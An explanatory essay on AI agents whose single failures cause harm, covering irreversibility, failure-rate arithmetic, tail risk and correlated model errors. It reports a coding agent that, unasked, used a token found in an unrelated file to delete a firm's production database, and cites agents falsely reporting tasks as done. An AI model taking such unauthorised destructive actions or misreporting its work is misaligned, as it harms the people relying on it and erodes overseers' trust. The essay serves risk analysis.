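# Deployment Risks Where a Single AI Failure Is Itself the Harm

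## Background: agents, irreversible actions and the cost of one failure

A company has an AI system do its routine database maintenance. The system completes several thousand tasks correctly, but in one it deletes the live database that the company's customers use. No attacker was involved, and the system's success on the other tasks does not restore the data.

Cases like this belong to a class of deployment risk in which a single AI failure is itself the harm. They arise when people use AI for legitimate work on something valuable, such as live software, money or medical care. They differ from misuse, where somebody wants a harmful result and can often keep trying until the AI produces one. The class matters more as companies let AI systems act as well as answer, because people may not have time to notice a wrong action as they would a wrong answer.

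### How an agent acts

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same definition. Its examples of actions are running code, calling outside services and sending messages to other agents. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program turns some of that text into actions.

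*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the user's instruction with background material, such as a list of the available tools, into one long text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, a structured request for one action, such as running a command. The program executes the call, appends the result to the text and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message with no tool call.

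Suppose an agent is told to install some software and the disk is full. The model may return a call that lists the largest folders. The program runs the call and adds the list to the model's input, and the model then returns a call that deletes the largest folder. Unless the program pauses for approval, it deletes the folder before anyone has read the model's output. As Bolin points out, a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the machine, and its closing message only signals that it has stopped.

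Credentials and permissions determine what a tool call can access or change. A credential is secret text, such as a password or an access token, that a program uses to prove to a service that it may act. A permission is a rule about what the credential's holder may do there, such as read, change or delete records. The service gives the same access to any person or program that presents a valid token. An agent that finds a token with broad permissions in a file can therefore do whatever the token allows, even if the person who created it intended it for a much narrower task.

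A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. The sandbox Bolin describes covers only the command-running tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere run outside it and have to enforce their own limits.

### Production, staging and the missing undo

Software companies usually keep more than one copy of their system. Production is the live software and data that the business and its customers depend on. Staging is a test copy, where developers can try changes and break things without doing much harm. This separation protects production only as long as an agent working in staging cannot get a production credential. In April 2026, an agent working in the staging environment of PocketOS, a small software firm, used a token from an unrelated file to delete the firm's production database, according to the founder's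 account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect with acceptable effort and expense. Whether an action is reversible depends as much on its surroundings as on the action itself. If an agent deletes a company's order records, the company can restore them in a few minutes from a fresh backup. If the last backup ran overnight, the company loses a day's orders, and if there is no backup, it may go out of business. Emails and payments to strangers are harder to take back because they have left the company's control.

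Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, distinguishes two kinds of irreversible damage. Some damage is irreversible because the available tools cannot undo it, as with deletions and sent messages. Other damage is irreversible because the agent acted without required authorization. Khurdi built AgentRelBench, a test in which agents work on a simulated company's records and a program compares the whole database before and after. In the benchmark's main task, an agent must wait for a review board's approval before it pushes a change through. An agent that goes ahead without approval may have changed only a single field, which anybody can set back, but doing so does not supply the missing approval.

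Calling a missing approval irreversible stretches the word somewhat. If a colleague resets the field before anyone relies on it, the firm has suffered little more than a breach of procedure. But if engineers have already installed the change, the damage may be as lasting as that from a deletion.

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by agents on its public service in late 2025 and early 2026 and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most of these presumably did what the user wanted, and 80% of all calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. The estimate is rough because Claude classified each call in isolation, and whether a deletion is final often depends on a backup that can't be seen from a single call.

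### One success or one failure

An attacker who wants to break into a program can run an AI model against a copy of it on a private machine. If ninety-nine attempts fail and the hundredth produces a working break-in, the attacker has what they need and has lost only some computing time. Judging that danger requires knowing the model's peak capability, the hardest thing it can do on a good attempt.

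The database owner is in the reverse position. Ninety-nine correct maintenance jobs each save a little, but a failure on the hundredth can do more damage than all those savings are worth. The owner therefore needs to know the system's worst-case reliability, meaning how rare and how limited its most severe failures are across all its use. In practice, this means a bound on the probability of such failures, because nobody can promise that there will be none.

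Two measures used in testing agents partly capture this contrast. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines pass@k as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and pass^k as the chance that all k succeed. An agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, but succeeds in all three only about 42% of the time. Even a high pass^k doesn't establish worst-case reliability, because it doesn't measure how much harm a failure causes. An agent that stops harmlessly on every fourth task has a low pass^k but may never have damaged anything, while one that almost never fails may destroy data when it does.

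Many situations lie in between. Attackers sometimes need reliability too, because an intruder on a guarded network cannot retry freely if a clumsy attempt sets off an alarm. A developer who reads every change before accepting it can tolerate a coding agent that is often wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant yet unacceptable as an autonomous system. Much depends on whether somebody notices the failure in time, whether they can repair it, and how much time or money the repair takes.

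People may not notice that an agent has failed, because agents sometimes report a task as finished when the state of the system shows otherwise. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined this kind of false success. Within each benchmark, its rate ranged from 13% for some models to 89% for others. In tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service, the rate was 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44–52% where none could, but the study had too few settings with such a check to establish that it caused the difference.

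Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found a similar dependence on feedback in recorded runs of agents on long tasks. Software-engineering agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases and still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. Agents that operated a computer through a terminal usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of tasks, because they lacked equally rich feedback. Such feedback can help an agent fix a bug in its code, but it arrives too late to help when the agent has deleted a file that nobody has copied.

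### Low stakes and high stakes

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) makes this difference in timing precise. Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend, and a situation is low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number ...". Only the system's average performance matters, measured over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. When circumstances change, the system may make bad decisions until developers retrain it, but the total harm is small.

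His formal version uses three quantities. T is the number of decisions the system makes. The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for the most that any single decision can gain or lose, assuming that all later decisions are good ones. And k is the delay, in decisions, before developers can train the system on what has happened. The goal is a total result that falls short of a well-behaved system's by no more than an amount of the order of

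ρ × k × √T.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps working.

Over 10,000 decisions with a delay of one, and ignoring constants, the permitted shortfall is about 100ρ. If the worst a decision can do is misfile a support request at a cost of $1, the shortfall is $100, or a cent per decision. If a decision can destroy a database worth $1 million, the shortfall is $100 million, and the guarantee is worthless to a firm with less than that to lose. Christiano notes that the bound is meaningful only when ρk, the total damage possible before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake. A longer delay k raises that total, so an agent that works unsupervised all night can do a great deal of damage even if each action does little.

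Christiano was worried about AI systems that corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, rather than about office software, and he set those dangers aside to study a simpler problem first. He did not equate low stakes with safety, because he thought a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps could still go badly wrong if people did not understand the steps.

Christiano calls the other half of the problem "handling catastrophes". His earlier post *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. The label "high-stakes" comes from *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a study by the research group Redwood Research. In Filan's interview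 *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits the two-part split to Christiano.

Ziegler and colleagues define a high-stakes setting as one with an ordinary measure of average performance and a separate notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid. In their experiment, a harmless stand-in for such a setting, a language model continued short stories, and a "catastrophe" was any new sentence that injured a character and that a filter failed to catch. They assumed that people can recognize a catastrophe when they see one but cannot review every output. Reviewers might check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but they could not check hundreds of millions in use.

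Ziegler, like Christiano, had in mind a loss of human control over AI, which is far more serious than the loss of a database. But the firm that owned the database faces the same kind of problem, because one decision does more harm than the firm can accept, and the firm can learn from it only afterwards.

### Three kinds of failure and one score

Suppose an agent is asked to move last year's orders into an archive. It may hit an error and stop, leaving the orders where they were. It may archive the wrong year, an error somebody can repair by moving the records back. Or it may cause lasting damage by deleting orders that exist nowhere else. A repairable error can also become lasting damage over time, for instance if nobody notices the mistake until the old backups have expired.

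Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, mostly ignore these differences. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives agents real problems from open-source software. An agent passes only if its change fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others, and every other outcome counts as a failure. If two agents each complete 950 of 1,000 tasks, both score 95%, even if the first leaves the remaining 50 undone and the second leaves 40 undone, makes repairable errors in nine and wipes an irreplaceable database in one. Several papers have criticized this kind of scoring, including *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) and *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), which contrasts the deletion of a production database with a misspelled command.

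Agents can also do lasting damage in runs that pass. One agent that Rahman and colleagues studied ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the benchmark scored the run as solved. Rahman and colleagues audited 2,518 runs for safety and found 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

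Khurdi found that a checker written around a task's goal can miss damage outside it. On the review-board task, three models caused 20 damage events between them, and the underlying test environment's own checker passed 18 of those runs. It checked only the two fields the task was about, but in those 18 runs the agent had altered something else, such as a description or an implementation plan. Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage frequent, so these figures don't show how often it occurs in ordinary work.

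A safety score can account for severity, but averaging can still hide the difference between frequent minor violations and rare grave ones. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, then subtract the result from one. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a grave one as 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does an agent that commits grave ones in 1%. They leave safety out of their overall reliability average because grave violations are rare and good results elsewhere would hide them.

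How often agents take destructive actions varies with the test. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), agents could call a forbidden destructive tool in 8,496 runs and did so in 75 (0.9%). The rate stayed low even for the weakest models. Counting all 75 runs as ordinary failures would lower the average success score across the 8,496 runs by less than one percentage point.

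## How a small failure rate becomes a large risk

A failure rate describes the risk of a single action or task, but a company that uses an agent every day faces the combined risk of all of them. An agent that takes a destructive action in 0.9% of runs, as in DynamicMCPBench, is unlikely to do damage in any one run but has about a 60% chance of taking such an action at least once in 100 runs.

### From one action to many

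Let p be the probability that one action ends in a specified bad outcome, and let N be the number of actions, or exposure. Suppose that p is the same every time and that failures are independent, meaning that a failure on one action makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The agent then gets through one action safely with probability 1 − p, through two with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and through all N with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

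1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p there is a simpler version. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is then almost exactly −p, so (1 − p)^N is almost exactly e^(−pN), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one failure is therefore approximately

1 − e^(−pN).

The chance of at least one failure depends only on pN, the average number of failures across all uses. If developers halve an agent's failure rate and its owner then uses it twice as much, that chance stays the same.

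If an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each action, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% over 1,000 actions, 63% over 10,000, and more than 99.99% over 100,000. The 63% figure is lower than some people expect because one failure per 10,000 actions is only an average. Some sets of 10,000 actions have two or more failures, and 37% have none.

A failure rate per action is easy to confuse with a rate per task, which can be much higher. An agent that takes 100 actions per task, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, has about a 1% chance of disaster per task. The number of actions, N, should include only those that could cause the outcome. Reading a file, for example, can't delete it. For irreversible mistakes in Anthropic's sample, N would be only about 8,000, so a rate of one mistake per 10,000 irreversible calls would give about a 55% chance of at least one mistake.

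An owner usually needs the calculation in reverse, starting from a tolerable chance of failure and asking how reliable the agent must be. To hold the chance of any failure to r over N actions, the failure rate must be at most

p = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/N),

which for small r is close to r/N. Holding the chance to 1% over a million actions therefore requires a failure rate of about 1 in 100 million. A short trial gives almost no evidence about a rate that low. An agent that fails once in 10,000 actions is 10,000 times too dangerous for this job, yet it would get through a trial of 1,000 actions without a single failure about 90% of the time.

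Real actions don't all carry the same risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a general version of the formula that gives each query its own probability. Failures aren't always independent either, but r/N is still a safe target, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. When failures tend to occur together, the chance of any failure is usually lower than the formula gives, but the owner may suffer many at once.

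### Adding severity

The formula treats every failure alike, however much damage it does. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposed a way to account for both likelihood and severity. A risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The analyst lists each scenario with its probability and damage, and the paper defines risk as the whole list.

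For the agent that archives old orders, the list might include a 1-in-50 chance of stopping with an error (ten minutes of somebody's time), a 1-in-500 chance of archiving the wrong year (an afternoon's repair) and a 1-in-100,000 chance of deleting the only copy (possibly the end of the business). No such list is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick add a final line, "other", for everything the analyst hasn't thought of, and they want it to have a probability like the rest. Leaving that line out amounts to setting its probability at zero.

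Kaplan and Garrick considered the common definition of risk as probability *times* consequence misleading, and preferred probability *and* consequence, because multiplying the two makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites their approach, and describes risk by the whole probability distribution of outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues also credit Kaplan and Garrick for the safety score they use for agents. The score does multiply probability by consequence, but they also publish the two factors separately.

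Comparing two imaginary agents shows how much severity can matter. A completed task is worth $10 to the owner, an ordinary failure costs $5 and a catastrophe costs $1 million.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 90% |
| Tasks ending in catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Average earned from completed tasks | $9.90 | $9.00 |
| Average lost to ordinary failures | $0.05 | $0.50 |
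| Average lost to catastrophes | $100.00 | $1.00 |
| Average result per task | −$90.15 | +$7.50 |

Agent A loses about $90 per task on average, while agent B earns about $7.50. But A scores higher on a benchmark that counts completed tasks, 99% to 90%. A would probably also earn more in a practical trial of 1,000 tasks, because it has a 90% chance of causing no catastrophe in that many tasks. If it causes none, it earns its owner about $9,850, while B typically earns about $8,500.

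Eliminating all of A's ordinary failures would add about 15 cents to the value of each task. To make A as good a bargain as B, A's developers would instead have to bring its catastrophe rate below about 1 in 425,000.

Kaplan and Garrick also draw risk as a curve, which gives the probability of losing at least a certain amount. They warn that two curves can differ without either clearly being the bigger risk. The curves for A and B cross because B is ten times as likely as A to lose at least $5 on a task, but A is a hundred times as likely as B to lose $1 million. The bottom row of the table compares A and B by reducing each curve to one average. Kaplan and Garrick accept that analysts can do this, but only "at the cost of a great loss of information". Whether that information matters depends on who bears the financial loss.

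### When the average is enough

For ordinary failures, the average cost is a good guide to the actual cost. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks and fails on 1% of them, and each failure costs $5. The expected cost is $500, and the actual total will seldom fall outside $400 to $600. The total is this predictable because the losses are many, small and independent. The owner can also recover from any of them.

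Catastrophes don't cancel out in this way, because a single one can bankrupt a firm before it has earned enough to cover the loss. Suppose a firm has $200,000, uses agent B and saves everything it earns. It makes about $8.50 per task before any catastrophe, so it needs to complete about 94,000 tasks before it can afford to lose $1 million. The chance that a catastrophe comes first is about 9%, even though B is profitable on average. A company with billions in reserve could use the same agent and sensibly treat it as earning $7.50 per task.

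Expected loss is therefore an adequate guide when stakes are low in Christiano's sense, but a poor one when a single loss can end the business or a patient's life. The benefits to a hospital's other patients can't bring back one who died.

### Looking at the worst cases

Banks have long needed a measure that gives more weight to rare, large losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, describes two such measures in *The market risk framework* (2019). Value-at-risk is the loss a bank can expect not to exceed at a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. Expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond that point, which is roughly the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

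Suppose one agent's mistakes cost its owner $10,000 every month. Another agent's mistakes cost nothing in 99 months out of 100 and $1 million in the remaining one. Both cost $10,000 a month on average. At 95% confidence, value-at-risk is $10,000 for the first agent and zero for the second, so by that measure the second looks safer. Expected shortfall, the average cost of the worst five months in 100, is $10,000 for the first agent and $200,000 for the second, so by this measure the second looks riskier.

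The Basel Committee replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall in its rules for banks' own risk models, after banks had lost heavily on trading in the 2008 financial crisis. The committee said the older measure did not sufficiently capture tail risk, the part of total risk that comes from rare, very severe outcomes. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for AI agents, although it focuses on attacks. Most of an agent's behavior does almost no harm, so the average harm can stay low even if a few outcomes are extremely harmful. The paper uses a related measure that gives more weight to worse outcomes.

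Expected shortfall still depends on what share of the worst outcomes the analyst averages. For agent A, the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks is about $2,000, because nothing went wrong on most of those tasks. The average reaches the full $1 million only when the analyst narrows the share to the worst 1 in 10,000. For rarer catastrophes, the analyst has to look further into the tail, where there is less data.

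### Failures that happen together

The discussion so far has treated each owner's risk as independent of the others'. If 10,000 firms each have a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of losing $1 million to an agent, the expected total loss is $1 million a year, whether or not the failures are independent.

If the failures are independent, the yearly total stays close to the average of $1 million. In about 37% of years no firm fails, in another 37% exactly one does, and seven or more fail only about once in 12,000 years. If the failures all share one cause, no firm fails in 9,999 years out of 10,000, and in the remaining year every firm loses $1 million at once, for a total of $10 billion.

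Each firm faces the same risk in both cases and could not tell from its own records which one it was in. The difference matters to anyone who depends on many of the firms at once, such as their customers, their lenders or an insurer that covers them all. Even if only a tenth of each firm's risk came from a common cause, there would be a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of losing the whole $10 billion.

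Correlated failures are failures that tend to occur together because they share a cause. Firms that use the same model share its flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, deleted the files of several users. Firms may also share a software update or a tool with a dangerous default setting. Failures can also be correlated within a single firm. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method. If all the agents use the same language model, its errors can turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". The risk is smaller in this system because the agents construct the portfolios with conventional programs, which don't share the model's errors. It arises mainly where the agents judge one another's work.

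### Whether different models fail differently

Having a different model check an agent's actions provides much less protection if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent wrongly tries to delete something in 1 of 10,000 actions, and a second model reviews each deletion and misses 1 bad one in 100. If their mistakes are independent, a wrongful deletion gets through once in a million actions. But if the reviewer makes the same mistake in half of the agent's wrongful attempts and approves the deletion, one gets through about every 20,000 actions, which is 50 times as often.

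Software engineers had the same hope decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

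Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson reported implies that there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight of the 27 programs failed.

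The specification doesn't seem to have caused the shared faults, since it had already been used in an earlier experiment and revised. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, their answers were strikingly similar. Shared training at one university can't explain the common faults either, because in a preliminary analysis each of them appeared in programs from both universities.

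Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, and had originally concluded only that the method may be less reliable than one would predict by assuming that its versions fail independently.

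Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It used the same specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million random inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Much of the overlap came from one geometrical mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle passing through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary. This mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' agents and in different languages.

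Majority voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while the average group of three failed on 131. Part of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. No group of three failed more than 419 times. This is a large improvement for an owner worried about the worst case, but it is limited because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make.

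Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the promised benefit remains in practice, using programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of problems solved without any error from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the versions, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

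The same pattern appears when models answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since any two good models will agree on many correct answers. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

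Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so diversity may be harder to obtain as models improve. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. They also found that a model acting as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers correct when it would have made the same mistake. A firm that has one model check another's work should expect it to miss some errors for this reason.

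Researchers can dispute how much of this agreement is surprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some questions are hard for everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the same leaderboards with a statistical model that allows for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the earlier study.

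But Jo and colleagues also found a problem with their own correction. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which one would expect to resemble each other, the excess agreement shrank to the level of noise. If all the models in a sample miss the same question, the statistical model attributes the misses to the question's difficulty, which leaves no excess agreement to explain. As they added other companies' models, the similarity among OpenAI's reappeared. They conclude that the amount of excess agreement depends on how an analyst defines independence and which models are compared, and that their data can't show which explanation is right.

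A similar difficulty affects a result in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The study measures error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so if three good forecasters all correctly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error without having made a mistake. Some of the models had probably also seen some of the answers in training.

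Much of this dispute makes no practical difference to an owner. Knight and Leveson observed that in operation it doesn't matter why programs fail on the same input, only that they do. If 10,000 firms' agents all mishandle the same confusing backup system, the firms lose their data together whether the cause is shared training or the system's difficulty. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because switching to a different model may avoid a flaw that came from training but won't help if the system confuses every model.

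Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how well a program could compress their answers together. Groups of five chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. This reduction is far smaller than independent failures would provide.

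All these studies used short programs, exam-style questions or forecasts, and none measured how often two agents destroy the same kind of data. They are still a good reason not to trust an estimate made by multiplying two small failure rates together.

### Whether worst-case reasoning forbids everything

No agent has a failure rate of zero, so a standard that rejected any chance of catastrophe would rule out every agent. It would also rule out human database administrators, who sometimes delete the wrong table. Such a standard can't help anyone choose between agent A and agent B.

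Kaplan and Garrick addressed this objection in their discussion of acceptable risk: "Risk is never zero, but it can be small." No risk is acceptable on its own, because a rational person would take one only in return for some benefit. Even a risk that brings a benefit is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely, or if a cheap precaution would reduce the danger. It therefore makes sense to compare the costs, benefits and risks of the available options, including carrying on without the agent.

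Kaplan and Garrick made a similar reply to critics who distrusted a well-known study of nuclear reactor safety because no list of possible accidents can be complete. They agreed that the list was incomplete but denied that this was an argument against reactors, since the list for any alternative would also be incomplete. The reply works less well for a new AI agent. By their own account, the main evidence about unforeseen accidents is how long people have operated something without one. Companies have decades of experience with human administrators and very little with the latest model, so the line marked "other" should have a higher probability for the agent.

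Worst-case reasoning requires a bound on the probability and severity of failure that matches the exposure. Other industries already set such bounds. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is very strict but isn't zero.

Suppose an owner will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe per year. At 100 tasks a year, the agent can have a catastrophe rate of up to 1 in 10,000 per task, and agent A meets that limit. At a million tasks a year, the limit falls to 1 in 100 million, and even agent B, at 1 in a million, would have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. But an agent that meets the limit may still not be worth deploying. Agent A would earn about $985 over its 100 tasks, which is poor compensation for a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

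The owner can also make failures less severe. Suppose reliable backups, which neither agent can damage, reduce the cost of a catastrophe from $1 million to $1,000. Agent A is then worth about $9.75 per task and agent B about $8.50, so A becomes the better choice even though it fails as often as before.

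## What happened when agents deleted production data

Backups limit the damage from a deletion only if the agent can't delete them too and the owner knows they exist. PocketOS, the firm whose database an agent deleted in April 2026, had usable backups, but for about two days its founder believed the newest was three months old. This is the best documented case of its kind, because the founder and the company that stored the data both published detailed accounts. The accounts agree on the main events but conflict on some details.

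### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to take reservations, collect payments and track their vehicles. It stores its data with Railway, a cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent was doing a routine task in the firm's staging environment on a Friday afternoon. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time.

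The agent ran into a credential mismatch, which usually means that a password or token isn't the one a system expects. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing web addresses for its services through a command-line program, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deleting volumes.

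The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, the name of the operation and the volume's ID, a string of letters and digits that doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production. The API carried out the request without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

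Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. He restored the service from a three-month-old copy, which lacked every reservation and customer added since. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from calendars, emails and records from the payment processor Stripe. Stripe went on billing some newer customers who had no account in the restored database.

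The deletion took place on Friday 24 April, although the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) implies Saturday 25 April. Crane published his post on that Saturday and wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon". He also placed it one day after an announcement that Railway made on 23 April. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also gives 24 April.

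Roughly 30 hours passed between the deletion and Crane's post, during which Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Some reports, including *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, mistakenly describe this as a "30-hour outage". Crane's customers were already working again from the old backup by the time he posted, though the missing three months of data took longer to recover. According to Leib, Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, but the copy of his announcement in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) is dated Monday 27 April, perhaps because of a difference in time zones.

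Railway appears to have recovered everything. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS was running again "with all their data", and Crane publicly confirmed the recovery. Articles that describe a permanent loss were either written before the recovery or copied from ones that were. The harm was two days of disruption and emergency work at PocketOS and the rental companies that depended on it.

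Abdelwahab also explained that deleting the volume through the API set off a second deletion, which made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data center fails, even if a customer hasn't arranged any backups. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. If so, most of the two days passed before somebody who could restore the data took up the case.

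Crane's accounts of that delay are hard to reconcile. In his first post, he said he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted Cooper's reply that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Later in the same post, he complained that Cooper had not personally responded in public. After the recovery, he told ABC News that Cooper had stepped in "the moment he found out".

At least one other Railway customer had the same problem. Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its website, but no such period for deletions made through its API. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation said. PocketOS got its data back after a post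 that drew millions of views, and a less visible customer might not have recovered theirs.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab listed narrower ones that cover a single workspace, project or environment within a project. He said PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available, but conceded that Railway's website made this the easiest kind to create. The narrower tokens limit which part of an account a program can reach, whereas Crane wanted a token that could only manage web addresses. A token restricted to staging would have protected the database, but one restricted to the live project might not have, since the live volume was presumably part of that project.

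### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. This answer is the most widely quoted part of Crane's post, where he presented it as the agent's testimony, "on the record, in writing".

An agent's explanation of why it deleted data is weak evidence of the cause. As Live Science pointed out, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation, and it may tend to produce what the user seems to want. Parts of the answer can still be accurate. If the conversation contains the deletion request and the agent's rules, the model can correctly repeat that it sent the request and that a rule existed. But it composed its account of why it sent the request afterward, in answer to an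 angry question, and it could have written something equally fluent if the cause had been different.

Text the model produced just before the deletion, such as a plan that called the volume a staging volume, would be better evidence of what it believed. Crane published the command and the confession but no such text. A mistaken belief is still likely, because the agent was working in staging and deleting the live database would not have fixed a credential there. Abdelwahab similarly said the agent had treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated, but he could see only the request that reached Railway.

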